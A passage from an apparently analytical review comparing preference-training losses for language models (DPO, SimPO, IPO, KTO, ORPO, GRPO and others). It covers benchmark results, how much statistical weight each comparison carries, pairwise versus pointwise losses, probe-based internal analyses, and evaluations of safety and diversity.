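The ranking of the methods changed at seven billion parameters. Li reports GSM8K scores of 85.8% for SimPO, 83.9% for DPO, 81.4% for IPO, 80.2% for KTO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 75.8% for the starting model. At the smaller scale, SimPO had been the worst method and supervised fine-tuning had scored higher than DPO.

Li trained the 7B models with low-rank adapters but updated all the weights of the smaller ones. To check whether this difference caused the reversal, Li also trained a 3B model both ways. SimPO scored 6.9% with either method, below the starting model's 10.7%, and adapters changed the other scores by less than two points. Model size is therefore the more likely cause, although Li had no 7B runs without adapters.

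Much of the reversal comes from the format of the answers. These scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format, so a method that teaches a model that format can make the model look much better at mathematics than it is. Under a more lenient rule for finding the answer, the 7B scores are 85.0% for DPO, 83.1% for IPO, 82.5% for KTO, 81.0% for SimPO and 80.3% for supervised fine-tuning, and SimPO drops from first to fourth. The effect is even larger for the 3B starting model, which scores 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one.

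The two-point lead over DPO is also weak evidence. Li's seed fix covers only the 1.5B and 3B models, so the 7B scores effectively come from one run per method. If the two models' answers were independent, sampling error from the 1,319 test questions alone would give the difference between their scores a standard error of 1.4 points.

Default settings may account for some of SimPO's poor results. With Li's $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, SimPO's target gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses is $\gamma/\beta=5$ per token, a probability ratio of about 150. Its gradient factor, $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\delta)$ for a gap of $\delta$, falls by only 4% as the gap grows from 0 to 1, so pairs the model has already learned keep nearly all their weight in training. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on a 7B Qwen 2.5 model, the best values were $\beta=20$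 and $\gamma/\beta=0.8$. With these values, the factor falls by 98% over the same range. SimPO then scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 83.0% for DPO. The default settings can't explain the reversal by themselves, because Li's 7B run used them too.

### Online training and other tasks

The largest gain over DPO in Li's experiments came from online reinforcement learning. A version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token reached 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points above DPO in the runs with corrected seeds. Each run took 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO. At half a billion parameters, the same method scored 1.5 points below DPO, which Li attributes to the smaller model producing too few correct solutions to learn from.

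Generating fresh responses did not alone guarantee an advantage. Two other online methods, which compute the loss over whole responses, scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions also beat DPO by 5.3 points without any online data. The 8.9-point gap therefore reflects the combined effect of changing the loss, data and feedback.

The differences nearly disappeared on benchmarks other than GSM8K. Five 1.5B models spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH. Their order also changed, with SimPO rising from last to second and online GRPO falling from first to fourth. The MATH ranking means little, though, because each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points with 5,000 problems. On three benchmarks of general reasoning, the averages for six methods ranged from 59.0% to 59.5%.

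Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter on tasks outside the training data. A simpler reading is that training hardly changed the models' accuracy on those tasks, since the starting model averaged 59.3%. Two policies that have barely moved from the same starting point will score similarly, whichever losses they were trained with. The results don't show what would happen if the training data had covered those tasks.

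### Eight losses with separate tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for good settings instead of relying on defaults. They first fine-tuned each base model on UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, and then trained it with each loss on UltraFeedback. They removed the supervised terms from ORPO and ASFT, since the first stage had already provided supervised training, and added a beta parameter to both losses. For most methods they tried at least six betas and three or four learning rates.

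On the TL;DR summarisation task, tuning mattered more than the choice of loss. Adjusting beta raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. After tuning, all eight methods had win rates between 87.2% and 92.6%.

The methods separated into two groups when tested with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The third column shows whether a loss has the same first full-batch gradient direction as DPO.

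| Loss | Kind | First gradient parallel to DPO's | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO (comparison term) | Pairwise | No | 28.3% |
| IPO | Pairwise | Yes | 28.2% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | No | 27.7% |
| DPO | Pairwise | Yes | 26.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | Yes | 23.2% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Yes | 23.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Yes | 23.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | No | 20.8% |

The fine-tuned model scored 10.3% before preference training, so every loss improved it substantially. The pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones. They also did better on ArenaHard and MT-Bench, two other tests in which a language model judges the responses. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, the actual division gave the largest difference in the pairwise losses' favour on all these measures. The resulting p-value is $1/70$, or 0.014, the smallest this test can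 produce.

The direction of the first gradient predicts these results poorly. IPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all start training in exactly the same direction as DPO, but only IPO reaches a similar score. SimPO and ORPO start in other directions and still score about as well as DPO. The score gap between DPO and NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, which are pointwise losses, must therefore arise after the first step.

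Each loss's score is the best from its own search, and a longer search is more likely to produce a high score by luck. This would tend to narrow the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses, since NCA, which is pointwise, had 36 combinations of settings, while the pairwise losses SimPO, DPO and IPO had 7, 18 and 18. The learning rates are a more serious concern, because NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all did best at the lowest rate in the search, and an even lower one might have narrowed the gap. On Mistral 7B, however, all four pairwise losses also did best at the lowest rate, and each still beat every pointwise loss on all three measures.

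The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is less clear in easier and harder settings. On TL;DR, the pointwise APO-Zero had the highest win rate. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, the two kinds differed by an average of only half a point on AlpacaEval 2 ($p=0.057$). On mathematics with Qwen 2.5, they were close at seven billion parameters. At 14 billion, the pairwise losses averaged 31.5% to 32.8% over six benchmarks and the pointwise losses 30.8% to 31.0%, but the pointwise Cal-DPO had the highest GSM8K score of the eight losses, 87.6%.

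### Does the score matter less than the comparison?

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise matters more than the score it gives each response. Their results support this for log-ratios and odds. ORPO and ASFT both use odds but ended 7.4 points apart at eight billion parameters, while ORPO and DPO use different scores and ended 1.4 points apart.

A cleaner test used the same score in a pairwise and a pointwise loss. With AlphaPO's score, the 14B mathematics average was 31.6% for the pairwise loss and 29.2% for the pointwise loss. With a score based on the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, from a variant called f-DPO, the averages were 28.4% and 27.5%, respectively.

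The pairwise version did better in both comparisons, but the f-DPO results weaken the claim that the choice of score matters less than whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. Although the f-DPO loss is pairwise, it did worse than all four of the original pointwise losses, and replacing DPO's score with f-DPO's lowered performance by 4.4 points. The claim holds for log-ratios and odds but not for every possible score.

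### Biases shared by both responses

The proposed explanation for the gap concerns the average score that a policy gives the responses to a prompt. Gorbatovski and colleagues use the term "prompt-specific bias" for the difference when every response to one prompt scores higher than the responses to another. Adding the same amount to both responses' scores doesn't change a pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference between them, but it usually changes a pointwise loss.

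For losses based on log-ratios, this is another way to describe leaving the pair direction. If a loss weights the chosen gradient by $A$ and the rejected gradient by $B$, raising both log-ratios by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by

$$\varepsilon\,(B-A)$$

This is zero exactly when the two weights are equal. DPO's weights are always equal, but those of NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero are generally equal only at the start of training.

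According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, removing these biases uses capacity that the model could otherwise use to rank harder pairs. The model has enough capacity for both on an easy task and too little for either on a very hard one, so pointwise losses fall behind only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

In one experiment, small artificial networks had to rank pairs of numbers. Some runs included a prompt-specific bias, created by adding the same amount to both responses for half the prompts. All the losses reached the same accuracy when this bias was absent. When it was present, pointwise losses removed more of it than pairwise losses did and were less accurate in networks with about three hidden units. The gap disappeared in networks with more than four. Prompt-specific bias was also higher after pairwise training in the eight-billion-parameter Llama models, though results for the smaller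 model were mixed.

This evidence supports the claim that the two kinds of loss treat shared biases differently. It is weaker evidence that this causes the difference in win rates. An eight-billion-parameter model may not run short of capacity the way a network with three hidden units does. Without a separate measure of difficulty, researchers can also label a task easy or hard after seeing whether a gap appeared. At the betas that worked best for the Llama model, the two weights stay nearly equal unless the log-ratios grow well beyond the tens.

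The explanation also complicates work on likelihood displacement, in which both responses in a pair lose probability and their average log-ratio falls. DPO does nothing to reverse this fall, while the three pointwise losses push the average back up. Models trained with the pointwise losses still had lower win rates, so opposing displacement doesn't by itself make a better model.

### Similar scores and different internal changes

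Models with similar scores may differ in how training changed them internally. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of three to four billion parameters with PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO. For each layer, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to distinguish chosen from rejected responses using the difference between the model's internal vectors at the end of each response.

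On Qwen3-4B, the MT-Bench scores were 7.39 after DPO, 7.33 after SimPO and 7.28 after KTO, compared with 7.35 before training. In the probe results, KTO made the chosen and rejected responses easier to separate, DPO made them harder, and SimPO left them about the same. Sinha and colleagues also decomposed the internal vectors into *features*, directions that tend to be active for particular kinds of text. DPO rotated many of the features that the trained model shared with the original, and they think this rotation lowered the separability.

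The comparison is a limited test of the losses because KTO, PPO and GRPO used differently formatted versions of the data, and the MT-Bench scores come from only 80 judged turns per model. Separability also doesn't measure behaviour, since a model could encode a distinction that doesn't affect its output. The effects also varied between models, with ORPO sharply weakening a feature linked to preferences in the Llama and Qwen models but not in SmolLM3.

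ORPO's scores depend heavily on the details of training, so knowing which method was used isn't enough to predict how a model will behave. Training with ORPO lowered the Llama model's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12, but ORPO had the highest mean among Li's variants. Without its supervised term, it also had the highest win rate in Gorbatovski and colleagues' main comparison.

### Safety, diversity and unfamiliar prompts

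A single score can also hide differences between kinds of behaviour. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on instructions and safety data. A larger Llama model judged the responses on factual accuracy, safety, conciseness and *proactivity*, meaning whether the model offers a constructive alternative when it refuses a harmful request. On 1,920 responses, human annotators agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity.

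On prompts similar to the training data, models trained with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO had comparable factual accuracy. On unfamiliar prompts, the DPO and KTO models were more accurate than the other two. The PPO and DPO models were the safest, while the ORPO model's safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar prompts. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed differences that matter for deployment.

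The comparison also depended on the sampling *temperature*. KTO was the most accurate at a low temperature, which concentrates the output on the most probable tokens, while DPO was more accurate at a high one. Tests that use only the most probable tokens, as Li's do, can't detect such a difference.

Janiak and colleagues measured diversity by generating 16 responses to each prompt and comparing their wording and meaning. The methods had similar overall diversity. Preference training generally seemed to make responses less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone, according to a measure based on meaning. Equal diversity doesn't imply similar policies. A policy that gives answers A, B and C equally often is as varied as one that gives D, E and F equally often, but the two have no answers in common.

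### Agreement on individual prompts

None of the four comparisons appears to report the KL divergence between two trained policies or how often the two give the same answer to the same prompt. Gorbatovski and colleagues measure KL divergence only from each policy to a reference model.

Agreement on GSM8K would be easy to calculate, because Li has released the raw outputs. The natural baseline is the share of questions that only one of two DPO runs with different seeds answers correctly. If that share were 25%, and the share for a DPO run and an IPO run were 26%, changing the loss would have had little more effect than changing the seed. If the share for DPO and IPO were 40%, the policies would differ substantially even with equal scores.

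Measuring KL divergence would take more work, since it requires sampling responses from one policy and calculating their log-probabilities under both. Researchers would also have to say whether the figure was per token or per response, because two policies can be almost identical at each token and still be easy to tell apart from a full response. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so an average of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. A typical response would then be about seven times as probable under the policy that generated it as under the other.
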